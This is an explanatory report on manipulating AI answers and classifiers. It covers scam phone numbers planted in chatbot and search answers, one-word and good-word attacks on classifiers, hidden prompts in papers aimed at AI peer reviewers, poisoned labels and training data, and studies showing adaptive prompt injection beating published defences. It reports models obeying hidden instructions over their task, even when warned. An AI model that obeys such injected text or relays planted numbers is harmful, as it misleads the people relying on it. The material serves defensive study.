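Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima* reports that the researchers called some of the numbers. The people who answered offered help with a flight booking or a bank account, and the conversation could then turn to payment card details. The calls are good evidence that the fraud is real. The figure of 374 counts the brands that scammers targeted, so it doesn't show how often a chatbot gives a customer a false number. IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* notes that the count comes from the researchers' company, Vigilance Security, and that nobody has established the campaign's full extent.

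Earlier tests by another security company, Aurascape, did look at the answers. According to AM 920 The Answer's *Aurascape Researchers Expose New AI Attack*, which carries the company's press release, an AI assistant gave a scam number as the official reservations line of Emirates, and gave the same number for British Airways. Gizmodo identifies the assistant in the Emirates case as Perplexity, but reports that its own quick test didn't produce a false number. Answers vary from one query to the next, so both results can be right. If 10,000 people ask for an airline's number and 1% of them get a false one, 100 customers may call a scammer, but a journalist who asks five times has about a 95% chance of never seeing it.

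There is also evidence that people call such numbers. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK identified three false customer-service lines for the airlines SAS and Norwegian, according to Dagens PS's *5 000 samtal till falsk SAS-support*. Phone companies have recorded more than 5,000 calls to them since 1 September 2026, over 900 of which lasted more than ten minutes. One traveller, Carl Petter Benestad, made three payments during a call after his flight was cancelled. But the scammers had also spread the numbers on Instagram, and call records don't show where each caller found the number.

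*Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) traced some false phone numbers to hacked websites. Travel Noire's *Scammers Are Manipulating Google's AI Search Results To Target Travelers* describes several of her findings. Google's AI Mode, which answers searches in conversation, recommended a supposed "escalation line" for Swiss International Air Lines, citing a hacked fertility clinic's website. Someone who saw the clinic's name in a list of search results might wonder why it was publishing an airline's number, but the AI answer gave the number directly, so a reader could call without opening the page.

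Marcia Hannon was trying to change a Swiss flight for a group when she searched Google for a phone number and reached a scammer, who sent her a payment form with the airline's logo. American Express blocked a $4,500 charge. Dagens PS reports that the number came from Google's AI Mode, but Travel Noire says only that she found it through a Google search, so it is unclear whether an AI answer misled her.

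A wrong phone number isn't proof of an attack either. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, covers 178 questions about brands put to seven models. The agency reports that only 64% of the numbers matched the brand's own customer-service page. That overall figure is hard to reconcile with its results for individual models, because the least accurate scored 68%. Even 68% would leave many mismatches, though, and some may be outdated numbers from third-party directories. To show that someone planted a number, an investigator has to find the page it came from or call the number and see who answers.

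Planted falsehoods can serve political ends too. In July 2024 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading AI models on stories linked to a Russian influence operation. The models repeated the false stories 31.75% of the time, according to Lawfare. Some of the sources were websites posing as local American newspapers, such as the "Boston Times". The models are now old, so today's rate may be quite different.

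Southern (2026) reported in June, in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, that Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine. But when Lasker and his colleagues reported the false numbers, Google told them that its reward programme for security flaws did not cover misleading AI-generated information. The two positions are compatible if Google regards planted numbers as spam, to be dealt with by removing pages, rather than as a fault in its AI. OpenAI closed the researchers' report because it considered the findings not reproducible. The companies whose names the scammers used mostly replied that nobody had broken into their systems, so the problem was not theirs to fix.

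Couch-Friedman was still finding false numbers in Google's AI answers in October, four months after Southern's report. Rutgers University deleted the fraudulent files from its website when she alerted it. But removing a page doesn't always remove its number from AI answers. Lasker's team found that the answers still drew numbers from archived copies of deleted posts.

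## How are classifiers manipulated?

Attackers usually want a classifier to assign a particular label, such as "harmless" for their own item or "harmful" for someone else's. They can alter the item, corrupt the examples the classifier learns from, or overload the people who review its flags.

| Aim | Example | Evidence of real use |
|---|---|---|
| Get a bad item passed | A spammer adds friendly words to an advertisement so that it scores below the threshold | Common in spam |
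| Get an innocent item flagged | A shopkeeper's rivals report her honest account as a fraud | Documented on social media |
| Corrupt the training labels | Fake accounts mark a spammer's emails "not spam", and the filter learns from those marks | Documented on social media |
| Flood the reviewers | Someone posts thousands of harmless items that he knows the filter will flag | A known tactic, but without a well-described case |

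### Adding harmless words

Much of the early research on these attacks concerned spam filters. Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that standard methods of training a filter fail because they assume spammers won't react to it. The paper treats filtering as a game, as Hardt and colleagues later did with classification in general. In its experiments, a filter designed to expect the changes that take a spammer the least effort did much better than an ordinary one.

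Suppose a simple spam filter gives weights to only five words: "pills" 3.0, "free" 1.5, "thanks" −0.9, "meeting" −1.2 and "Tuesday" −1.4. The last three have negative weights because they appear mostly in legitimate emails. The filter adds up the weights of the words in each email and blocks the email if the total is above 2.

| Words in the email | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| free, pills | 4.5 | Blocked |
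| free, pills, thanks | 3.6 | Blocked |
| free, pills, thanks, meeting | 2.4 | Blocked |
| free, pills, thanks, meeting, Tuesday | 1.0 | Delivered |

A spammer can get past a filter by adding words with negative weights, which count as evidence that a message is legitimate. The advertisement stays intact, so the reader still sees it. A filter that ignored negative weights would stop this trick, but it would also block a pharmacist's email thanking a colleague for Tuesday's meeting about free pills.

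Spammers can get past a statistical filter by adding words that are common in legitimate email. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek measured how well this works in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), when spammers were already using the method widely. An attacker who got no feedback from the filter could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer. An attacker who could send test messages and see which ones arrived needed only 30.

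### Changing a single word

Newer classifiers use context as well as individual words, but changing one word can still change the label. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024; journal version July 2025), an MIT-led study, tested this on BERT, an early language model that developers often adapt to sort text, and on its smaller version, DistilBERT. In one example, a classifier repeatedly mistook business news for technology news when the word "online" was inserted.

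The researchers first measured how powerful each word is. They took the sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly, and counted the share whose label changed when the word replaced one of the others, trying every position. They call this share κ. A classifier's robustness, ρ, is then

ρ = 1 − (the average κ of all the words in its vocabulary)

On news articles, BERT had a ρ of about 91%, so a word picked at random would fail to change the label of 91% of the sentences. But an attacker would pick the most powerful words. For the top 0.1% of the vocabulary, about 30 words, κ (the share of sentences whose label a word can change) reached 38.7% on news and 49.4% on film reviews.

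The attack tries the 50 most powerful words in different positions, then keeps the result that a program rates as most fluent and closest to the original meaning. As a defence, the researchers retrained each classifier on sentences with one word changed but the original label kept. The program had predicted that many of these changes would cause mistakes. The table shows the share of correctly labelled sentences on which the attack succeeded.

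| Material | BERT | BERT, retrained | DistilBERT | DistilBERT, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 82.7% | 33.7% | 89.9% | 43.1% |
| Film reviews | 93.5% | 61.8% | 73.2% | 73.4% |
| Short film-review sentences | 82.1% | 68.8% | 85.1% | 73.0% |
| Hate speech | 92.1% | 64.4% | 94.2% | 68.4% |

Retraining lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points, but the attack still worked on at least a third of the sentences in every test. With DistilBERT on film reviews, retraining did not help. Chandler (2025), in the MIT News article *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, describes the best result as a fall in the attack's success rate from 66% to 33.7%. The 66% is for a classifier that the team had already retrained with random word changes. The rate for the original classifier was 82.7%.

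Some of the successes weren't really deceptions, because the new word changed what the sentence meant. Human judges thought the original label still applied to 87% of the altered news sentences and 93% of the altered film reviews. If those samples were typical, the true success rates against the original BERT were about 72% and 87%.

This is a laboratory attack. To find the powerful words, the researchers used the classifier's internal calculations, which an outsider can't normally see. But they point out that an insider could compute the list and leak it for anyone to use. The targets could be valuable, such as Chandler's example of a bank that uses a classifier to stop its chatbot from giving customers financial advice.

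### Language models as graders

Developers can also ask a language model directly for a label or a grade. An attacker can then tell the model what to answer. Pandey and Bhujang used notes claiming false authority to get 68% of attacks in security logs labelled benign. An attacker can also rephrase text so that the model no longer treats it as something to judge. In *Toward a Safer Web*, Aldahoul and Zaki (2025) turned false headlines into multiple-choice questions beginning with "why", which take for granted that the event happened. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, was poor at flagging the falsehoods in this form, although the researchers had asked it to answer the questions, not to check them. It did much better when they gave it a database of known false headlines to compare with the text, but such a database wouldn't include new falsehoods.

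Changing a paper's style alone can raise the grade an AI reviewer gives it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, had a language model rewrite only the abstracts of research papers, about 3.5% of each paper's text. Their program typically wrote four versions, had an AI reviewer score each one six times, kept the best and repeated the process for five rounds. This took about five minutes and cost about $1 per paper.

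One study tested three styles of rewriting on 80 papers that conferences had rejected. The best of the three rewrites produced a statistically significant rise in the AI reviewer's rating for about 38% of papers. Where a rewrite succeeded, the rating rose on average by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. Luck can't explain the 38%, because three tries with a 5% chance of a false positive would produce at most 15%. The study also reports that ratings rose at all for more than 60% of papers. That is much weaker evidence, because scores vary from one review to the next and the best of three useless rewrites could beat the original about three times in four.

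Human reviewers may also prefer a clearer abstract, so part of the gain could be deserved. But the AI reviewers also raised their scores for soundness, even though a new abstract can't make an experiment sounder. The result comes from an experiment, and it would be hard to tell whether authors already rewrite their abstracts this way, because it looks like ordinary editing.

### Hidden instructions to peer reviewers

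Some authors have tried the cruder method of hiding instructions in their manuscripts. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported that 17 manuscripts on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, contained hidden text asking AI tools for a good review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science. The authors used white text or tiny fonts, expecting some reviewers to give the manuscript to a chatbot. *Nature* separately found 18 such papers, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some researchers are hiding secret messages in their papers*.

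*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Zhicheng Lin, 2025) also found 18 manuscripts with hidden prompts. Ten contained a request for a positive review, three contained an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained a detailed outline for the review, with strengths to praise and only trivial weaknesses. Several manuscripts used identical wording, which suggests that authors copied the text from one another. Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites or in published papers, but he regards 18 as a minimum, since authors could hide a prompt during review and delete it before publication.

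A professor at Waseda University who co-authored one of the papers told Nikkei Asia that the hidden text was "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI" at conferences that forbid it. A co-author at KAIST, a South Korean university, called the practice inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn from a conference. Lin rejects the Waseda professor's defence because every prompt he found would have helped its author. An author who only wanted to expose a reviewer could tell the model to write about a completely different paper.

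Evidence on whether such prompts work is mixed. In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) asked four chatbots whether a journal should accept each of 180 medical manuscripts, then asked again after adding hidden text that requested the opposite recommendation. The recommendation changed in 608 of 720 cases (84.4%), ranging from 57.2% for Claude Opus 4 to 100% for DeepSeek-V3. It still changed in 76.8% of cases when the researchers told the models to disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript. With this instruction, Claude detected the hidden text in 98.8% of manuscripts but still changed its recommendation in 38.9%.

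These totals mostly describe an attack that no author would make on his own paper. The chatbots had initially accepted 643 of the 720, so the hidden text usually asked for a rejection. In the 77 cases where it asked for acceptance, the chatbots complied in 58 (75%) without the warning and in 31 (40%) with it. The warning therefore cut the success rate of the attack that authors have actually tried by almost half, although the researchers conclude that warnings don't meaningfully help. Both rates may be too high, because the chatbots accepted most manuscripts and might have accepted some of the rejected ones on a second reading without any hidden text. The reviewer's request also matters, since hidden prompts had no effect in Lin's own test when he explicitly asked the model for a negative review or critical comments.

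Hidden prompts have since reached published papers. According to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation*, the publisher Taylor & Francis announced on 19 November 2026 that it had retracted a biomechanics paper whose authors confirmed hiding a prompt in the revised manuscript. It is unclear whether any reviewer gave the manuscript to a language model, so the prompt may have had no effect. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes another prompt, which Nick Brown, a researcher who looks for misconduct, found in a preprint. It was inside a figure, in tiny letters that matched the graph's colour. The journal version didn't contain it, which fits Lin's suspicion that authors remove the evidence.

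Job applicants and litigants also hide prompts in documents. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* cites a study of 196,682 résumés, about 1% of which contained hidden prompts. It also reports that a court sanctioned a man in Connecticut who had hidden instructions to AI models in a legal filing.

### How conferences responded

ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, decided for 2026 that hiding such a prompt is attempted collusion. If a reviewer then submits the favourable review that a language model wrote, the conference holds both the author and the reviewer responsible. According to *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) warned that it might reject every paper by any author of an offending manuscript, including co-authors who didn't know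 about the prompt.

ICML's organisers also used hidden prompts. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that they chose two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, and hid an instruction in the file telling any language model to include both in its review. They caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. These reviewers had written 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. Each submission had to name a reviewer, and the conference rejected 497 papers because their named reviewer had broken the rule. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and a person checked every case.

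Their preparations also showed that hidden instructions still worked on leading models in early 2026. Most of the models they tested followed the instruction, which was to include two odd phrases, more than 80% of the time. Models might follow a request for praise less readily, because it is more suspicious.

When another conference, NeurIPS, adopted the same approach later in 2026, the trap cast suspicion on innocent authors. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing for the conference, rejected a paper after noticing hidden text in it because he thought its authors were cheating. He withdrew his objection after finding similar text in a second paper. The organisers told reviewers who contacted them not to penalise the papers, but reviewers who never asked might still have penalised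 them. The phrases included "The claims of the paper", which a person might easily write, so finding it in a review is weaker evidence of AI use than finding two random phrases.

### False reports and poisoned labels

Platforms let users report abusive posts, and some also train classifiers on those reports. TSPA warns that people have manipulated these reports to harass innocent users. An organised group can therefore get posts removed and also train the classifier to flag similar ones later.

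Suppose that when five users report a post, a platform hides it and labels it "abusive" in its classifier's training data. Of 1,000 posts that mention a clinic, users have honestly reported 20, or 2%. Fifty people who want the clinic to close then report 200 harmless posts that support it. The platform hides those posts at once, and the share of clinic posts labeled "abusive" rises to 22%. The next version of the classifier may then treat the clinic's name as a warning sign and flag posts by patients the group has never heard of.

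Trained moderators give more reliable labels than users do, but they take longer and cost more. TSPA also mentions voting systems, which accept a label only if enough people agree. Voting works well against scattered mistakes, but the fifty people in the example have coordinated their reports. Requiring 60 reports would stop this group but leave up most real abuse, because few posts attract that many honest complaints.

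Attackers can also poison training data to make a filter more permissive. Spammers, for example, can post useful material until the filter stops treating their words as signs of spam. According to TSPA, an Arabic-language campaign did this successfully on Twitter to advertise Viagra, weight-loss products and hair treatments. Checking the labels may not expose the attack, because a moderator may reasonably mark the useful posts as harmless.

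Some classifiers judge a news story partly by its comments and shares, which an attacker can also manipulate. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys experiments in which researchers misled such classifiers by adding comments under a false story, leaving the story unchanged. Some of the added comments were real ones by other users. In other experiments, researchers planted a pattern in the training data that made a rumour detector fail whenever the pattern appeared. These experiments show that the attacks are possible, but not that real campaigns use them.

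### Flooding the reviewers

An attacker can defeat a system without making its classifier miss anything important. Suppose the message desk's staff can open 2,500 messages a day, and the classifier usually flags 2,093. An attacker then sends 5,000 harmless messages full of words that raise the score, and the queue grows to 7,093. If the staff open messages in random order, they reach only about 33 of the day's 95 flagged serious messages. The other 62 or so, all from people in danger, are left waiting in the queue, even though the classifier's recall is still 95%.

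The desk could raise its threshold to shorten the queue, but it would then clear more of the serious messages. If the attacker has a harmful item of his own, the higher threshold may let him get it through without altering it.

TSPA notes that people can also flood a platform's appeals process. A group that gets someone suspended with false reports could then file thousands of worthless appeals from other accounts, so that the suspended person waits longer to get their account back.

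## Can technical defences replace human checking?

No tested defence removes the need for people to check the output of a summariser or classifier, though several can reduce how much they have to check. Most of the defences target prompt injection, so they don't help when a summary accidentally leaves out a crucial last line. Requiring citations and comparing several sources can also reduce accidental errors.

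| Defence | Target | Effect on accidental errors | Left for people to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking untrusted text | Injected instructions | Little or none | Any summary of an outsider's text that matters |
| Filtering inputs | Injected instructions | Can add omissions by removing harmless text | What the filter removed, and attacks it missed |
| Training on known attacks | Injected instructions | Little or none | New kinds of attack |
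| Fixed choices | Injected instructions that lead to actions | Fewer inventions, but no place for the unexpected | Whether the answer is right |
| Citations | Unsupported statements | Fewer additions, but the same omissions | Omissions, and whether the source is true |
| Comparing sources | False or manipulative pages | Fewer errors from careless or outdated pages | Falsehoods that many pages share |
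| Screening training data | Poisoned examples | Untested | Flagged examples, and the model's behaviour |

### Separating instructions from text

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable because a language model does not keep commands and data apart. He contrasts it with SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent that attack because a database can keep the two separate.

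The simplest defence is to mark outside text as untrusted, as the labelled fields did in Pandey and Bhujang's test. Another, called sandwiching, is to repeat the user's request after the outside text. Developers can also train the model on examples of injected instructions until it usually ignores such instructions.

A filter is a separate classifier that reads the text first and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Like any classifier, it makes mistakes, and it sometimes blocks harmless text. If a filter at the message desk wrongly blocked 1% of messages, it would hold back about 1,000 harmless ones a day, and unless somebody read them, some customers in danger would get no reply. Google warns users that Gemini may leave suspicious content out of an email summary or refuse to write one. The warning at least gives users a reason to open the original email.

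A filter can also look successful because it discards too much. In *MINE* (2026), two defences blocked attacks by discarding the passage the model needed to answer a question. The share of correct answers fell to 6.2% with one and 9.8% with the other. The paper's own method removes only the suspicious part of the passage, which preserves more of the evidence.

Some defences rely on a secret. One, Data Sentinel, prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the outside text, and treats failure as a sign of injection. Another, MELON, runs an AI agent twice, the second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the agent tries to take the same action both times, the outside text probably caused it.

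### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs for a particular defence and revises until they work. Ten of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and two were meant to stop users from getting harmful material out of a model. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

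In one set of tests, the researchers wrote a program to search for attacks that worked. A language model proposed a wording, the program tried it on the defended system and scored the result, and the model used the best attempts to write new ones. This continued for up to 800 tries. In other tests, they trained the attacking model on its own successes. They also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to beat the defences by hand.

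The table shows the search program's results with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, as the agent. The agent had to do office tasks, such as managing a calendar, while the attacker tried to make it do something else, such as send an email. "Fixed attack" means a ready-made attack that isn't tailored to the defence. The number of tries is the median among successful attacks.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Tries needed |
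|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (marks text) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON (secret task) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

In the paper's most striking result, the success rate of attacks on Spotlighting and sandwiching rose from as little as 1% to more than 95%. The 1% is for Spotlighting on a model already trained to resist injection. Without Spotlighting, fixed attacks on that model succeeded only 5% of the time, so most of the apparent safety came from the training. The 95% doesn't apply to every model. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 47% of the time against Spotlighting and 69% against sandwiching, compared with 75% with no defence.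 Nasr and colleagues expect more tries would raise these rates.

Training on known attacks did no better. Against one such defence, MetaSecAlign, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Against another, StruQ, the adaptive attack worked in every case the researchers tried. The researchers also got past Data Sentinel every time, and made the model do the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended model would.

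Human contestants were even more successful than the search program. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the contestants, because many people could try each scenario and the program had only one run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

These tests measured whether an attacker could make an agent act, rather than whether he could corrupt a summary, which may be easier.

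### Why a fixed test overstates safety

If a filter blocks 990 of 1,000 known attacks in a test, the measured attack success rate is 1%. But an attacker needs only one of the ten that get through, because he can reuse it.

The developer may also have used those attacks, or similar ones, to build the filter. A good score then shows that the filter recognises old attacks, but is little evidence that it will catch new ones. Nasr and colleagues argue that no test can prove a defence secure. A test is convincing only if the testers seriously try to break the defence and fail.

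The result of an adaptive test also depends on how hard the testers try. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences. With Qwen3-4B, a small model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% for fixed attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. These increases are much smaller than most that Nasr and colleagues found, but a more determined attacker might do better.

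### Pop-ups that look ordinary

Web agents are AI systems that click and type on websites for a user. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested defences for these agents against pop-ups that looked like ordinary requests to sign in or prove that the user is human. The buttons led to a fake sign-in page, a request for permission or a harmful download. A language model could revise each pop-up for up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defence.

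The revised pop-ups succeeded 91.9% of the time on average against ten defences for agents that see only screenshots, and 92.0% against 11 defences for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. But most of the defences had barely worked against the original pop-ups, which fooled undefended agents about 90% of the time. Revising the pop-ups made the most difference against the few defences that had worked. Against SnapGuard, which examines screenshots, it raised the success rate from 24.3% to 78.3% for screenshot-only agents and from 15.9% to 80.6% for agents that also receive the list.

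Several defences stopped nearly all of an older set of pop-ups that stated the harmful request openly. The new pop-ups put the harmful address in the page's code, where a detector that sees only the screenshot can't find it. A human reviewer would also need to see the address.

The researchers then retrained one detector on their attack pages, and the attack success rate fell to 0%. But false alarms on harmless versions of the pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one type of agent and to 76.7% for the other. If a person had to review every alarm, the agent would save much less work. The 0% also seems to apply only to the original pop-ups, so it doesn't show whether the detector could withstand an attacker who revised them.

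### Limiting what the model can pass on

Developers can limit the damage from an injected instruction instead of trying to recognise it. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses two models. The first reads the untrusted text but can't act on it. It can send only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list that the developer wrote to the second model, which can act but never receives the text itself.

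In one of the researchers' examples, an online shopping agent's reading model turns each customer review into two whole numbers, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. An attacker can't fit a command into these numbers, and attack success fell to zero in the tests.

A model that can only output a number can still output the wrong one. A fake review full of praise may earn a high score, and so may a review that tells the model to give one. Jacob and colleagues don't claim that their defence protects against false information. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests on security logs, limiting the model to fixed answers reduced average attack success only from 26.6% to 11.8%. An attacker who wants the answer "benign" can still get it, because it is one of the answers the model is allowed to give.

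*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested two measures against 649 attacks that had all worked on an undefended agent. When the models exchanged messages in a structured format, 14.18% of the attacks still worked. When the model that read the text had no access to the tools for acting, only two attacks (0.31%) worked. None worked against both measures together. The set of attacks was fixed, but the result may hold up better than a filter's because the separation doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

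Separating the models protects an agent's actions more than it protects the user who reads its summaries. If a hidden instruction adds a false security warning to an email summary, the acting model may never receive the warning, but the user will still see it.

A fixed form can also reduce accidental omissions. If the desk's form includes the question "Does the customer mention a risk of harm?", the model has to answer it, whereas a free-form summary can skip the subject. But the form has no place to record a problem that its questions don't cover.

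### Checking statements against a source

Developers can require a model to cite a passage for every statement, and use a program to check that each passage supports its statement. This would catch "Customer has spoken to her doctor", because nothing in the message supports it. "Customer gives new address and requests form" would pass, even though it omits that she hasn't eaten since Tuesday.

A link alone does not guarantee that the source supports the claim, as the unsupported claims in Google's AI Overviews showed. Precise citations make human checking faster, because a reviewer can compare a statement with one passage instead of searching a long document. But the reviewer still has to read the rest of the document to find omissions, and the check would not catch false information in the source itself, such as a false phone number on a hacked website.

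### Comparing several sources

When a question has several sources, software can compare them and leave out the unreliable ones. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, propose a method that doesn't need to know the right answer:

1. The software splits the pages at random into two groups.
2. A model summarises each group and breaks the summary into single claims.
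3. The model checks each page against the claims from the other group, and records whether the page supports each claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. A page therefore can't influence the claims used to judge it.
4. The software scores each page by how informative its agreement with other pages is.
5. It drops the pages that score below a threshold, and the model writes a new summary from the rest.

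The score for a pair of pages is how often they agree on the same claim, minus how often their answers match on two different claims. The subtraction removes agreement that comes from a page tending to give the same answer whatever the claim. Suppose half of 100 claims are true. Two careful pages support every true claim and contradict every false one, so they always agree on the same claim. Their answers on two different claims match about half the time, so they score about 0.5. A page that contradicts everything matches a careful page half the time in both comparisons, so that pair scores zero.

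On average, the score for pages i and j is

2π(1 − π) × αᵢαⱼ × ηᵢηⱼ

Here π is the share of claims that are true, and α is how often a page takes a position. The last term, η, is the chance that a page supports a true claim minus the chance that it supports a false one. Lying lowers η, so an author who wants to appear in the summary does best by being accurate. One weakness is that if 95% of the claims are true, even two perfect pages score only 0.095, not far above the threshold of 0.06 that Jiang and colleagues used.

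Researchers tested the new method on two sets of questions. Each question had seven sources: four accurate ones, a brief but correct one, a false one and one with an injected instruction. An ordinary summary gave the right answer 25.1% of the time on one set and 15.6% on the other. The new method raised this to 72.3% and 77.1%. Keeping only the claims that most sources supported gave the right answer about 38% of the time on both. The new method cost about $0.07 per question.

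The same process also reduces accidental errors, because it can remove a page that is merely outdated or careless. But it needs several sources, and the message desk usually has only one account of a customer's situation.

The mathematical guarantee assumes that errors on different pages are independent. If ten sites copy the same falsehood, their agreement looks like confirmation. Jiang and colleagues suggest removing near-duplicates first, but an attacker can reword each copy. The experiment was also biased towards the correct answer, because a model had written the accurate sources by paraphrasing one reference answer.

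In a test against four colluding sources that contradicted every claim, the method gave those sources scores near zero, while a simple majority rule rewarded them. But scammers who want people to call a false number could publish pages that are accurate about everything except the number. Those pages would get high scores while corroborating the same false number. A person would still have to check the number with the company.

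### Poisoned training data

None of these defences helps much if the summariser learned to distort articles during training. An attacker can publish a dataset of articles and summaries in which some summaries reverse the article's tone, change a fact or add a stereotype. If a company trains a model on this dataset, the model may do the same.

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, look for poisoning among the training examples that influenced the model most, because a poisoned example is only useful to an attacker if it changes the model's behaviour. Their software estimates each example's influence and checks the top 20% for signs of poisoning, such as a summary that contradicts its article. It then partly reverses the training on the examples it flags. On average, 92.6% of the flagged examples were poisoned, and this reversal removed the effect of 85.3% of the poisoned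 examples.

An attacker who knows about the method can make poisoned examples harder to find by using ones with less influence. This cut the share that the software found from 90.4% to 73.8%. In the researchers' comparison, retraining the model without the flagged examples removed the poisoning completely and took 18 minutes, compared with 14 for the reversal. The reversal saves much more time with larger models.

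A company that has only the finished model can use a second test. Thota and Nilizadeh slightly changed the opening sentences of articles and measured how much more often the summaries left them out. Poisoned models were much more sensitive to the changes, and the test identified all of them with no false alarms. It also identified them under the three adaptive attacks the researchers devised, but outsiders might devise an attack that it misses.

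### What a beatable defence is worth

A defence that a determined attacker can beat may still stop most attackers. PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on Gemini and more than tripled the number of tries an adaptive attack needed to succeed. However, it also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

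Newer defences may do better. *CounterSteer* (2026) describes one that adjusts a model's internal calculations as it runs. Adaptive attacks succeeded about a quarter as often against this defence as against an undefended model. The defence was weaker against attacks that changed only a detail of an action the user wanted, such as who receives a payment.

Suppose an attack works 40% of the time without a defence and 10% with one, and staff notice one failed try in ten. An attacker who keeps trying until he succeeds or staff notice him will succeed 87% of the time without the defence and 53% with it. This is why David C recommends keeping records that reveal failed attempts. The benefit shrinks if the attacker can practise elsewhere, and Zhang and colleagues found that pop-ups revised against one agent usually worked on others.

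Defences can also reduce how many items people have to read. When the attacker in the earlier example flooded the desk with 5,000 harmless messages, the queue grew to 7,093, more than the 2,500 that staff could open. If a filter recognised 4,900 of the harmless messages by their repeated wording, the queue would fall to 2,193 and staff could read all of it. The attacker would then have to vary the wording, which takes more effort.

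Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, says the best current practice is to assume that a model will misbehave and limit the damage it can do. This covers accidents as well as attacks. David C likewise recommends ordinary software rules that restrict what a system can do, and advises against using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable. A benefits office, for example, could block any change of bank details until a caseworker has phoned the customer on a number already on file. The summariser might still repeat as fact a forged note that the customer has passed an identity check, but the note couldn't redirect the customer's payments without that call.

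## How well do human reviewers catch the tools' mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of the mistakes that technical defences let through, but in some experiments people missed 30% or more of what they were meant to find. Reviewers do especially badly when errors are rare, or when they check a summary against memory instead of the original. Lawmakers still rely heavily on human reviewers.

### What the law requires

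Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems effectively. These include some systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education and public administration. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Before anyone acts on a match from certain biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must confirm it separately, though the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

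These duties were to apply from August 2026 under the Act's original timetable. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

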